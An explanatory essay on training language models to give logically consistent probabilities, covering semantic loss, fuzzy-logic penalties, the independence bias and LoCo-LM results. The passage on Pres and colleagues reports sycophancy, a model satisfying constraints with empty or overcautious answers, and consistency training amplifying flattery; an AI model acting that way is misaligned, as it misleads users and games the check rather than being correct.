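# Training language models to give logically consistent probabilities, and what it does to their accuracy

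## Background: consistent probabilities and correct ones

Consistency training adjusts a language model so that the probabilities it gives to related statements do not contradict each other. Suppose a model gives probability 0.95 to "an albatross is a bird" and 0.40 to "an albatross is an animal". Because every bird is an animal, we can tell that at least one of these probabilities is wrong without knowing anything else about albatrosses. In the rule "if an albatross is a bird, then it is an animal", the "if" part is the premise and the "then" part is the conclusion. The conclusion must be at least as probable as the premise, and a requirement like this is called a constraint. Consistency training adds a penalty during training that grows when the model's probabilities break a constraint.

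### Training a model and reading a probability from it

A language model is a neural network, in effect a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text. They may then fine-tune it, which means training it more briefly on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose, such as questions with known answers.

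Both rounds work by lowering a loss, a number that measures how bad the current predictions are. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.30. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The training program moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of examples. A check that returns only "kept" or "broken" has no slope to follow, so researchers rewrite logical rules as functions of the probabilities that shrink gradually as the answers come closer to obeying the rules.

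There is more than one way to get a probability for a whole statement from a language model. Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2023), in *Teaching Probabilistic Logical Reasoning to Transformers*, used RoBERTa, an older model better suited to classifying text than writing it, as a classifier. They gave it a set of facts and rules followed by the statement, then passed its output through two extra layers and a sigmoid, the function 1/(1+e^(−s)), which converts any score s to a number between 0 and 1. A model that writes text can instead be asked a question. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, ask "Is an albatross a bird?" and take the probability that the next token is "yes" or a similar word. Some probability always goes to other words, so a cleaner measure is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability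 of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has probability 0.60 and "no" has 0.15, this gives 0.80. The wording of the question can change the result a good deal, so Calanzone, Teso and Vergari tried several wordings.

Another method is to skip the question and look at the probability of the statement's own words. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, give an example from a small open model. After the text "A computer is not an", the probability of "airplane" is only 0.0055, although the finished sentence would be true. The probability is low because the model has to divide it among everything that could sensibly come next, which they estimate to be about fifty words. After they corrected for that, the figure rose to 0.58. A third option is to have the model write down a number, but *Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out that this number can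 disagree with the token probabilities. A language model therefore has no single probability for an answer, and any claim that it is consistent applies to one way of reading its probabilities.

### Three sets of answers about Dave

An example from Nafar and colleagues is used throughout. The model receives three statements: Dave is big, big things are usually green, and green things are normally round. "Usually" means a probability of 0.90, and "normally" means 0.80. So "Dave is green" has probability 1.00 × 0.90 = 0.90, and "Dave is round" has probability 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. These calculations assume that Dave can't be green or round for any other reason. If he could, the probabilities would be higher.

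Each step gives a constraint. The probability of "green" must equal 0.90 times that of "big", and the probability of "round" must equal 0.80 times that of "green". The violation measures how far the answers are from meeting a constraint. In this example, we can use the absolute difference between the two sides.

| | Consistent and correct | Inconsistent | Consistent and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dave is big" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
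| "Dave is green" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| "Dave is round" | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Violation, big to green | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violation, green to round | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |

The answers in the last column satisfy both rules exactly, but each is half the correct value, even though "Dave is big" appears word for word in the text. Two of the three answers in the inconsistent set are correct. Ranking the columns only by how much they violate the rules would put the wrong answers level with the correct ones and ahead of the mostly correct ones.

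Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, call a prediction incorrect if it disagrees with what is known to be true, and call predictions inconsistent if they break a known rule. If the rules are right, correct answers cannot break them, so a violation proves that at least one answer is wrong. Following the rules, however, does not prove that the answers are correct. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150 percent. These forecasts are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution over possible worlds could produce them all.

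Consistency training can make a model's probabilities agree with each other without making them correct. In one test item from Nafar and colleagues, "the rabbit visits the lion" is certain, and a rule with probability 0.85 leads from it to "the rabbit visits the mouse". A model with ordinary training gave the first statement a probability of 1.00 and the second 0.50. After consistency training, it gave 1.00 and 0.85, which are both correct. But Nafar and colleagues describe this as the ideal case, and note that training could instead have left the second probability at 0.50 and lowered the first to 0.59. Those probabilities would also have satisfied the rule, since 0.59 × 0.85 is about 0.50, but both would have been wrong.

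### Why ordinary training does not secure consistency

The task loss is the ordinary training loss, which compares predictions with known answers. It is a sum with one term per question, and each term depends only on the model's answer to that question. Suppose the training data include the answer to "Is Dave round?" but not to "Is Dave green?" A model that gives 0.72 for "round" and 0.20 for "green" then achieves the lowest possible task loss. No term contains both probabilities, so no gradient adjusts one to be consistent with the other.

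A model that got every question right would be consistent, but a model that gets most questions right can still be inconsistent. Li and colleagues tested this on language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. If sentence P entails H, and H contradicts Z, then P must contradict Z. For example, someone on a train to Berlin (P) is travelling to Berlin (H), so they cannot be having lunch in Berlin (Z). Their model scored about 90 percent on the standard test, but in about 46 percent of the sentence triples where it judged that P entails H and H contradicts Z, it failed to conclude that P contradicts Z. Training on more labelled examples barely reduced the inconsistency. Across four rules of this kind, the model broke a rule in 14.8 percent of the cases where a premise held, whether it had trained on a twentieth of the labels or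 on all of them.

Larger models in the following years made more basic mistakes. Calanzone and colleagues report that LLaMa-2 70b answered "true" when asked whether an albatross is an organism and also when asked whether it is not one. Fine-tuning on separate facts can make a model less accurate and less consistent. In Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, a question-answering model trained on a list of facts, about nine in ten of them false, learned to label nearly everything false. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the true statements and labels few false ones as true, fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Among the rules whose premise it judged true, the share it kept fell from 0.83 to 0.72. This collapse shows a risk of fine-tuning on facts, but it isn't typical, because it was mostly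 caused by the high proportion of false statements in the list.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make the general case for scoring related answers together in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*. They argue that several familiar failures arise from specifying and judging a model's behaviour one input at a time. Their leading example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to think. Each reply may look reasonable by itself, and the fault appears only when someone compares the replies given to two users who ask the same question but lean opposite ways. So they propose a function that takes a group of questions and answers and returns 0 if the answers stand in the right relation and −1 if they do not. Training would then raise the function's average value.

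Supporters of training models for consistency give two main reasons. First, checking whether two answers agree is often much easier than producing the right answer, and it needs no answer key, so training can use unlabelled questions. Second, adding more ordinary data is unlikely to fix the failures that remain, because developers have already used most of the easily available text. The first reason seems much stronger to me.

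Evidence has supported the point about unlabelled questions better than the point about data. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which had not been trained this way, gave direct answers that were on average within about two percentage points of those implied by their answers to the component questions. Other current models did worse.

Pres and colleagues also concede that someone still has to state the constraints. A model can satisfy them with empty or overcautious answers, so they want to use the consistency term alongside an ordinary loss. They consider it an open question whether consistency reduces a model's useful flexibility. They cite an experiment by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training amplified sycophancy in models built for the test, which is possible because a model that flatters everyone is, in a sense, consistent.

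### Adding the violation to the loss

In its general form, the loss in consistency training is

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{violation}$$

The added term is the penalty, and λ, the penalty weight, sets how much a violation counts relative to an ordinary error. When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. With several constraints, the violations add up, each with its own λ if needed. The rules are used only during training. When the model of Nafar and colleagues later answers a question, it receives only the text.

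Suppose that, in the Dave example, the data contain the correct answer for "Dave is round" only, the task loss is the squared error, and λ is 1. The correct answers have a loss of zero. The inconsistent ones have a task loss of (0.36 − 0.72)², about 0.13, plus a penalty of 0.36, for a total of 0.49. The consistent but wrong answers have the same task loss and no penalty, so their total is only 0.13, even though they contain three errors and the inconsistent ones contain one. Training can close the gap between "round" and 0.80 times "green" by raising "round" or lowering "green", and the penalty's gradient doesn't show which of the two was wrong. Only the task loss can show that, and only for statements whose answers it includes.

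Logical rules can also be enforced after training. A solver, a program that searches for assignments satisfying a set of logical conditions, can flip some of the model's answers so that they agree as far as possible, but this adds computation to every response. Another method leaves the model unchanged and replaces its predicted probabilities with nearby ones that satisfy the rules.

Penalties of this sort are older than today's language models. In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced the semantic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that independently drawn truth values satisfy a logical formula. They added a weighted semantic loss to the existing loss of image classifiers. Their simplest rule was that a picture of a handwritten digit shows exactly one of the ten digits. With 100 labelled pictures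 and many unlabelled ones, the penalty raised accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 percent. It made almost no difference when every picture was labelled (99.3 against 99.4 percent). A simpler term that encouraged confident predictions gave 96.3 percent accuracy with the same 100 labels, so most of the gain was possible without the logical rule.

Li and colleagues applied the approach to language inference two years later and got a different result. One of their rules was that if one sentence contradicts a second, the second also contradicts the first. In one run, going by their counts for 100,000 sentence pairs, the penalties cut the share that broke this rule from about 16 percent to 1.3 percent, while accuracy on the standard test stayed at about 90 percent. Nafar and colleagues then wrote penalties for rules that hold only with some probability, as in the example of Dave. Calanzone and colleagues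 applied the semantic loss to the yes-or-no answers of models that write text.

A penalty can raise accuracy by twenty points or leave it unchanged, and the table about Dave shows how it could lower it. In existing models, coherence and accuracy are correlated. Potash found that within each of seven models, the less coherent answers had larger errors. Andrews and Sarkar found incoherence in all fifteen models they tested, and the more coherent models forecast more accurately. But coherence in these models was a by-product of how accurate their answers were. A model trained to reduce the violation can do so without correcting any answers. When does reducing the violation also make the answers more accurate?

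## Writing a penalty for rules that always hold

The penalty depends partly on how the developer turns a rule into a number. Ordinary logic covers only true and false, and there are several ways to extend it to the probabilities in between. These extensions give the same penalty when every probability is 0 or 1, but they give different penalties to the model from the earlier example, which gives "an albatross is a bird" (A) a probability p of 0.95 and "an albatross is an animal" (B) a probability q of 0.40. One popular extension penalizes even coherent answers.

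### Translations from fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces words like "and" with arithmetic. If A has degree of truth p, "not A" has 1 − p, which is 0.05 in the albatross example. "A and B" and "if A then B" each have three common translations, two of them named after the logicians Kurt Gödel and Jan Łukasiewicz.

| | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
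|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | pq = 0.38 | the smaller of p and q = 0.40 | p + q − 1, but at least 0 = 0.35 |
| If A then B | q/p, but at most 1 = 0.42 | 1 if q ≥ p, otherwise q = 0.40 | 1 − p + q, but at most 1 = 0.45 |
| If not B then not A | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The penalty for breaking a rule is either 1 minus the rule's degree of truth or the negative logarithm of that degree. Let p and q be the model's probabilities for A and B. For the rule "not A", the penalty is p or −ln(1 − p). For "A and B", the product translation with a logarithm gives −ln p − ln q, which is the ordinary cross-entropy for two statements whose correct answer is "true". For "if A then B", suppose p is 0.95 and q is 0.40. Because p is larger than q, the Łukasiewicz penalty is p − q, or 0.55, and the Gödel penalty is 1 − q, or 0.60. The product translation with a logarithm, which Li and colleagues used for language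 inference, gives ln p − ln q, or about 0.86.

In all three translations, "if A then B" has degree 1 exactly when q, the probability of B, is at least p, the probability of A, as coherence requires. The translations differ when q is below p. The Gödel value then depends only on q, so its gradient raises only q. The Łukasiewicz value depends equally on p and q, so training can also reduce the penalty by lowering p.

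Each of the three translations of "A and B" assumes something different about how often A and B are true together. If A has probability 0.95 and B has 0.40, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.40. Łukasiewicz gives the lowest possible value, Gödel gives the highest, and the product gives the correct value if A and B are independent.

The last row of the table shows that rewording a rule can change its penalty. "If an albatross is not an animal, it is not a bird" is logically equivalent to the original rule, but the product translation now divides 0.05 by 0.60, and the logarithmic penalty rises from 0.86 to 2.48. The Łukasiewicz value stays the same because it depends only on the difference between p and q. However, joining the rule to itself with "and" lowers its degree of truth from 0.45 to 0, since 0.45 + 0.45 − 1 is negative, even though the repetition adds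 nothing logically. The value stays at 0 when the probabilities change slightly, so there is no gradient to train on. The same happens when a developer joins several different rules that the model only half satisfies.

A rule's wording can even determine whether there is a penalty. Suppose p and q are both 0.50. "If A then B" then has degree 1, and so no penalty, in every translation. Logicians regard "not A, or B" as the same rule, but it has degree 0.75 under the product translation and 0.50 under Gödel's. Calanzone and colleagues criticize fuzzy penalties for this dependence on wording, which can greatly affect training.

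### Deriving the semantic loss

The semantic loss that Xu and colleagues introduced is the same for every wording of a formula. It starts from the possible worlds, meaning all the ways of making each statement true or false. Two statements give four worlds, and A → B (the usual notation for "if A then B") fails in only one of them, where A is true and B is false. If the truth values are independent, that world has probability p(1 − q). The rule holds in all the others, so the loss is

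$$L(A \to B) = -\ln\bigl(1 - p(1-q)\bigr)$$

Adding the probabilities of the three permitted worlds gives the same result, since pq + (1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p(1 − q). For the albatross, the rule holds with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.43 and the loss is 0.84. "If not an animal, then not a bird" fails in the same world, so it has the same loss.

Listing worlds soon becomes impractical because each added statement doubles their number, and thirty statements give more than a billion. Developers therefore use a compiler, a program that rewrites the formula as a circuit of additions and multiplications and reuses any part that occurs more than once. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023) set out the conditions for this in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints*. Each "and" becomes a multiplication, which is valid if its parts share no statements.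 Each "or" becomes an addition, which is valid if no two of its alternatives can be true together and all of them cover the same statements. The compiler rearranges the formula until it meets these conditions.

Calanzone and colleagues give a small example with two rules: a bird is an animal, and whatever breathes is an animal. Of the eight worlds, five are permitted. A circuit can split them according to whether "animal" is true. If it is, the other two statements can take any value, which contributes a factor of 1. If it isn't, both of the others must be false. With r for the probability that an albatross breathes, the probability of satisfying both rules is

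$$q + (1-q)(1-p)(1-r)$$

With r = 0.90, this is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.403. The calculation time is proportional to the circuit's size. In the experiments of Calanzone and colleagues, compiling a formula and computing its loss took 2.5 milliseconds. For some formulas, however, even the smallest circuit can be exponentially large.

The example also shows that the total loss depends on which rules are joined in one formula, a choice the semantic loss leaves open. As one formula, the two rules have a loss of −ln 0.403, or 0.91. As two separate formulas, they have losses of 0.84 and 0.78, which add up to 1.62. Rewording a formula without changing its meaning does not affect the loss.

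The person who writes the loss supplies the assumption of independence. Asking a model two separate questions gives p and q, but not the joint probability that A and B are both true. Richardson and colleagues describe the assumption as a deliberate simplification, in which the constraints alone express how the answers depend on each other. A developer could instead try to take the joint probabilities from running text, where each token depends on the ones before it, but Ahmed and colleagues explain that exact calculation is then intractable in general, even for a constraint on a single variable. Their approximation draws a sample text from the model, considers small changes to it and treats the positions in the text as independent of each other. With a rule that banned a list of toxic words, this method made a language model's output much less toxic and barely reduced the model's ability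 to predict ordinary text.

### A penalty on honest uncertainty

Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.3. These answers are coherent, and they may be the best available if the model has good reason to be unsure. The rule is that exactly one of the two is true. Semantic loss treats the two as independent, so the statement is true and its negation false with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the reverse has probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.58, and the loss is −ln 0.58, or about 0.545. The remaining 0.42 is the probability that both are true or both are false. Any coherent distribution gives those cases zero probability, and they are counted here only because the loss assumes independence.

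A developer could also write the penalty directly as

$$|p + p' - 1|$$

which is zero for 0.7 and 0.3. The table compares the two penalties for several pairs.

| Statement | Negation | Direct penalty | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.545 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.261 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.198 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

The incoherent pair 0.95 and 0.20 has less than half the semantic loss of the coherent pair 0.70 and 0.30. The loss reaches zero only when both answers are certain. Reducing it pushes the model further in the direction it already leans, which makes its answer worse if that direction is wrong. For example, the gradient leads from 0.7 and 0.3 towards 1 and 0, but from 0.4 and 0.6 towards 0 and 1.

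Adding ordinary training doesn't remove the effect. Suppose 70 percent of a group of statements are true and the model cannot distinguish them from the rest. The average cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives each statement 0.70. Now add the semantic loss for each statement and its negation, with a penalty weight of 1 and no known answers for the negations. The average total loss is lowest when the model gives each statement 0.85 and each negation 0. These answers are overconfident, and they add up to 0.85 instead of 1. The direct penalty would leave the statements at 0.70 and bring the negations to 0.30. Its weakness is that a model can also satisfy it by giving 0.50 to every statement and every negation.

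Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that this happens for logical rules in general. Their example is a traffic light on which red and green cannot both be on. Under independence, the rule holds with probability 1 minus the product of the two probabilities, so the loss is zero only if the model is certain that red is off or certain that green is off. A model that is unsure whether the light is red or green therefore cannot have zero loss. The general theorem is about implicants. An implicant is a partial list of truth values that is enough to guarantee the rule. Independent probabilities minimise the semantic loss exactly when they are certain of every truth value in some implicant. A → B has two simple implicants, "A is false" and "B is true", so the loss is zero only if p = 0 or q = 1. For a statement and its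 negation, every implicant fixes both, which is why both answers have to become certain.

They also show that the zero-loss solutions are often isolated from each other. A model has zero loss if it gives a statement probability 1 and its negation probability 0, or the reverse, but every path between these two solutions passes through positive loss. A model could avoid this problem by giving a probability to each combination of truth values. It could put 0.7 on "statement true, negation false" and 0.3 on the opposite, and the rule would hold with probability 1. However, the number of outputs would double with each added statement.

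In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) disagree about the cause, arguing that van Krieken and colleagues used a truncated loss. That loss covers only examples that satisfy the rule, while the full loss also covers examples that break it. In their test, handwritten digits stood for the two lights (1 for on, 0 for off), and the 3,200 training pairs included many with both lights on. Two independent networks, one for each light, showed no bias towards an arbitrary choice. But across 20 runs, a single network with one output per world tended to give most of its probability to one of the three permitted worlds, whichever permitted pair it saw. So a model that can represent uncertainty between worlds may still lose that uncertainty in training.

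Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) replied in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* with a proof that, under independence, a model can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of statements. The experiment is consistent with that proof, because each picture showed whether its light was on, which left nothing to be uncertain about. The remedy of adding examples that break the rule is also unavailable for most logical constraints on a language model, because no albatross is a bird but not an animal, and no statement is true together with its negation. Developers of language models use the truncated loss, which brings the bias towards certainty with it. That bias does little harm where the truth is settled and the training data include it, as with birds and animals, but it would make the loss a poor choice for forecasts or medical diagnoses.

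### Fixing the premise to its known value

Calanzone and colleagues (2024) call the models they trained with the semantic loss LoCo-LMs, short for "logically consistent language models". They used no separate task loss, so the constraints had to include the known facts. They explain that a plain implication doesn't do this. For the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal", a world in which the daffodil is mortal but not a flower satisfies the rule just as well as the correct one. They therefore combine the rule with the known truth value of its premise, and call the result factual implication.

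If the premise is true, only one world is left, in which both statements are true. The loss becomes

$$-\ln(pq) = -\ln p - \ln q$$

If the premise is false, the rule leaves the conclusion open, and the loss is −ln(1 − p), which depends only on p, the model's probability for the premise. For true premises, the factual implication loss equals ordinary cross-entropy with one extra known answer, the conclusion, which the rule supplies. Calanzone and colleagues note this equivalence.

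They trained models on three constraints:

- negation, by which exactly one of a statement and its negation is true;
- factual implication;
- a combined constraint, which joins a factual implication to the negation rule for both the premise and the conclusion.

When the premise is true, the combined constraint also leaves only one possible world, so the loss is cross-entropy on four statements at once. The bias towards certainty is harmless there because all four answers are known. When the premise is false, the conclusion could be true or false, and the loss still favours a confident answer about it, without favouring either one.

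### Results with few and many known facts

The data came from BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts such as "an albatross is a bird", each marked true or false. The training part has 1,072 facts about seven entities, including an albatross, a computer and a daffodil. The test part has 12,636 facts about 85 other entities. BeliefBank also contains 2,224 general implications, which gave 14,005 specific rules when applied to the training entities. Calanzone and colleagues split the training facts into 796 that can serve as premises and 276 that occur only as conclusions. A model trained on the 796 has to infer the other 276 from the rules.

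The first experiment used Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. One baseline was Macaw without further training, and another was ConCoRD, a system that Eric Mitchell and colleagues published in 2022. ConCoRD uses a second model to predict which of Macaw's answers imply or contradict each other, then corrects the answers with a solver. The remaining baselines were versions of Macaw trained with cross-entropy on the same facts as the LoCo version. In the table, "rules kept" again covers only rules whose premise the model classified as true.

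| Method | Training facts | F1, premises | F1, conclusions | F1, all | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw | none | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Macaw with ConCoRD | none | – | – | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Cross-entropy | first group | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| LoCo-Macaw | first group | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cross-entropy | 5% of all | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| LoCo-Macaw | 5% of all | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
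| Cross-entropy | 10% of all | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| LoCo-Macaw | 10% of all | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Cross-entropy | 75% of all | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| LoCo-Macaw | 75% of all | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The strongest evidence for the method comes from training on the first group only. There, cross-entropy produced the model that labelled nearly everything false, while LoCo-Macaw reached an F1 of 0.96 and kept 99 percent of the rules. LoCo-Macaw also beat ConCoRD on both measures, and it answered the test questions in 2,405 seconds, compared with ConCoRD's 3,669, because it needed no solver.

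The advantage shrinks quickly as the known facts are spread over both groups. With a random 5 percent of the facts, about 54, LoCo-Macaw was ahead by nine points of F1. With 10 percent, cross-entropy was slightly more accurate and LoCo-Macaw slightly more consistent. At 75 percent, the two satisfied the same share of rules, and cross-entropy was two points ahead on F1. Calanzone and colleagues don't report how much the results varied across repeated runs, so gaps of two or three points may be noise.

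The comparison in the first-group rows was also uneven. LoCo-Macaw was trained with the rules, so for each true premise its loss supplied the answer for the conclusion. The cross-entropy model was trained without those answers. A fairer comparison would apply the rules to the known premises, add the resulting facts to the cross-entropy model's training data and train it as usual. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that rules are an easy source of correct answers, but not that a special loss is the best way to use them.

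### Results for different constraints

The second experiment used LLaMa-2 7b, a 2023 model with about ten times as many parameters as Macaw-Large, and compared the constraints with each other. Each score below is an average over four wordings of the question. "Reverse" applies the rules in their negated form, as in "if it is not an animal, it is not a bird". "Negation" is the share of statements for which the model reversed its answer when the question contained "not". The overall average covers six scores, including two that the table leaves out.

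The last column gives perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, here from Wikipedia. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

| Model and training | Factuality (F1) | Implication | Reverse | Negation | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7b, no examples | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 52.30 |
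| 7b, a few examples in the prompt | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 52.30 |
| 7b, reasoning before the answer | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 52.30 |
| 70b, no examples | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 44.90 |
| 7b, cross-entropy | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 116.85 |
| 7b, negation | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 62.21 |
| 7b, factual implication | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 67.15 |
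| 7b, combined constraint | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 62.23 |

Training on factual implication gave nearly perfect scores for facts and for the rules used in training, but a score of 0.01 for negation. The model gave a statement and its negation the same answer in 99 percent of cases. A model that used only the animal and the property, and ignored the word "not", would behave this way. Training would not have penalized this, because a model could answer the facts and implications in BeliefBank correctly while ignoring "not".

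Training on negation alone was no better. Factuality fell slightly, from 0.27 to 0.22, as one might expect, since the constraint is equally satisfied when every answer is reversed. The negation score averaged 0.48 but depended heavily on the answer words. It was 0.92 for "true" or "false" and 1.00 for "yes" or "no", but 0.01 for "correct" or "incorrect" and 0.00 for "right" or "wrong". Calanzone and colleagues trained with two pairs of answer words, apparently the two that scored high, and what the model learned was tied to those words. Training on the combined constraint generalized much better, with negation scores between 0.76 and 0.91 for all four pairs.

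The model trained on the combined constraint had the best average, well above that of the 70b model, but its factuality was 23 points lower than that of the model trained on factual implication. Logic doesn't require this loss, since a model with every answer right would satisfy both constraints. Calanzone and colleagues regard such losses as normal when one model has to meet several objectives. They advise developers to train on the constraints that matter for the intended use, and to combine all of them if in doubt. I think a constraint should also be tested separately even if it seems to follow from another, because someone who looked only at facts and implications would have called the factual-implication model a near-complete success.

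Calanzone and colleagues also write that their training does not harm fluency, which is a generous reading of the perplexities. The combined constraint raised perplexity from 52.30 to 62.23, or 19 percent, and factual implication raised it by 28 percent. Both increases are far smaller than the one from cross-entropy, which more than doubled perplexity. For the newer Llama 3.1 8b, the reported perplexity is 78.22 both before and after training. An exact match would be surprising for a model whose parameters had changed, and the second figure may repeat the first. On the other measures the newer model behaved much like the older one, with its average rising from 0.52 to 0.78.

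Negation rules are also useful because each one carries more information than an implication. Richardson and colleagues measure how easily a model can satisfy a constraint by chance, by giving every statement a probability of one half. An implication then holds with probability 0.75 and a negation rule with probability 0.50. The information in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over that probability, which gives 0.415 bits for the implication and 1 bit for the negation rule. A known answer to a single question also carries 1 bit, so a developer needs many implications to match a few known answers.

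Models also need help with negation. Richardson and colleagues tested twelve open models with up to 14 billion parameters, before any fine-tuning. None beat chance on more than about 23 percent of the negation items, though this only required giving a statement and its negation probabilities on opposite sides of one half.

### Transfer to other facts

Two further tests checked whether the training carried over to other collections of facts. One used ConceptNet, a large database of everyday knowledge. Calanzone and colleagues trained LLaMa-2 7b with the combined constraint on properties of six broad categories, such as "dog" and "boat", and tested it on 432 narrower categories that should inherit those properties. Factuality rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and negation from 0.26 to 0.42, but reverse implication fell from 0.84 to 0.59. The overall average rose from 0.53 to 0.65. The benefit was smaller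 than on BeliefBank.

The other test applied the models trained on BeliefBank, without changes, to EntailmentBank, a set of 302 chains of scientific reasoning. A high score on this test is poor evidence that a model has learned to reason from one statement to the next, because every statement in the set is true and a model that always answers "yes" can never break an implication. The factual-implication model kept 98 percent of the rules at every chain length, while the untrained model kept 87 percent in the shortest chains and about 60 percent in the longer ones. When required to answer "yes" or "no", the factual-implication model answered "yes" to 2,557 of the 2,635 statements and "no" to none, and gave 78 invalid answers. The combined-constraint model, which sometimes answered "no", kept about 69 percent of the rules, less than the untrained model kept in the shortest chains.

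### Results on tasks with many constraints

More recent evidence on the semantic loss comes from outside language-model training. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate written descriptions of rules into formulas, then trained ordinary classifiers with those formulas on 18 tasks, many involving images. The semantic loss had a penalty weight of 1 throughout. Each classifier produced a separate probability for every output, as the independence assumption requires.

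With correct formulas written by experts, the share of predictions that satisfied the rules rose by about 0.09 on average, while F1 rose by only about 0.01. When the task was to predict how people rank kinds of sushi, the classifier learned to produce valid rankings but learned little more about people's preferences. The share of valid predictions rose from 0.06 to 0.88, while F1 rose only from 0.16 to 0.18 and plain accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.72. On a sudoku task, the share of valid predictions rose only from 0.11 to 0.23, but F1 rose from 0.74 to 0.85. The size of that F1 gain is uncertain because the scores varied a good deal between the five runs.

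The difference makes sense given how much each rule excludes once some of the answers are in place. In a sudoku, a few correct digits rule out most of the wrong ones for the neighbouring cells, but a valid ranking can put the items in any order.

Mistakes in the formulas mattered mainly when they excluded correct answers. One language model wrote a formula that allowed only 2 percent of the valid combinations. Training with it lowered the share of valid predictions from 0.66 to 0.42 and F1 from 0.79 to 0.75, because the penalty conflicted with the known answers. Formulas that allowed too much usually did little damage. On an image task with ten classes, training with a formula that allowed 19 times too many combinations still raised the share of valid predictions by 0.02 and lowered F1 by only 0.01. When the written descriptions were less detailed, only about half of the usable formulas were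 correct, and one of the faulty ones lowered the share of valid predictions on its task from 0.91 to 0.03.

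## Writing a penalty for rules that hold with some probability

The rule that every bird is an animal has no exceptions, but most useful rules do. Two people who have a child together, for example, are often married but not always. Saeed, Ahmadi and colleagues (2021) report in *RuleBert* that only 11 percent of the 7,015 rules defined for DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia, have a confidence above 95 percent. A penalty for the other rules has to include each rule's probability. It also needs an assumption about what else could make the conclusion true, and where that assumption is wrong, it penalizes correct answers.

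### The product constraint

Penalties for exceptionless rules are zero only when the conclusion is at least as probable as the premise, which a rule with exceptions doesn't require. In the Dave example, "big" has probability 1.00 and "green" should have 0.90. The product translation gives the rule a degree of truth of 0.90/1.00, and training with it would keep raising the probability of "green" until it reached 1.00. If the text said "seldom" (0.15) instead of "usually", the correct answer of 0.15 would have a logarithmic penalty of 1.90. Higher answers would be wrong but have smaller penalties, and only an answer of 1.00 would have none.

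Nafar and colleagues therefore use an equation. Their method, Probabilistic Constraint Training, requires

$$|P(q) - P(p_1) \cdots P(p_n) \cdot Pr| = 0$$

where p₁ to pₙ are the premises, q is the conclusion and Pr is the rule's probability. The left side is the violation.

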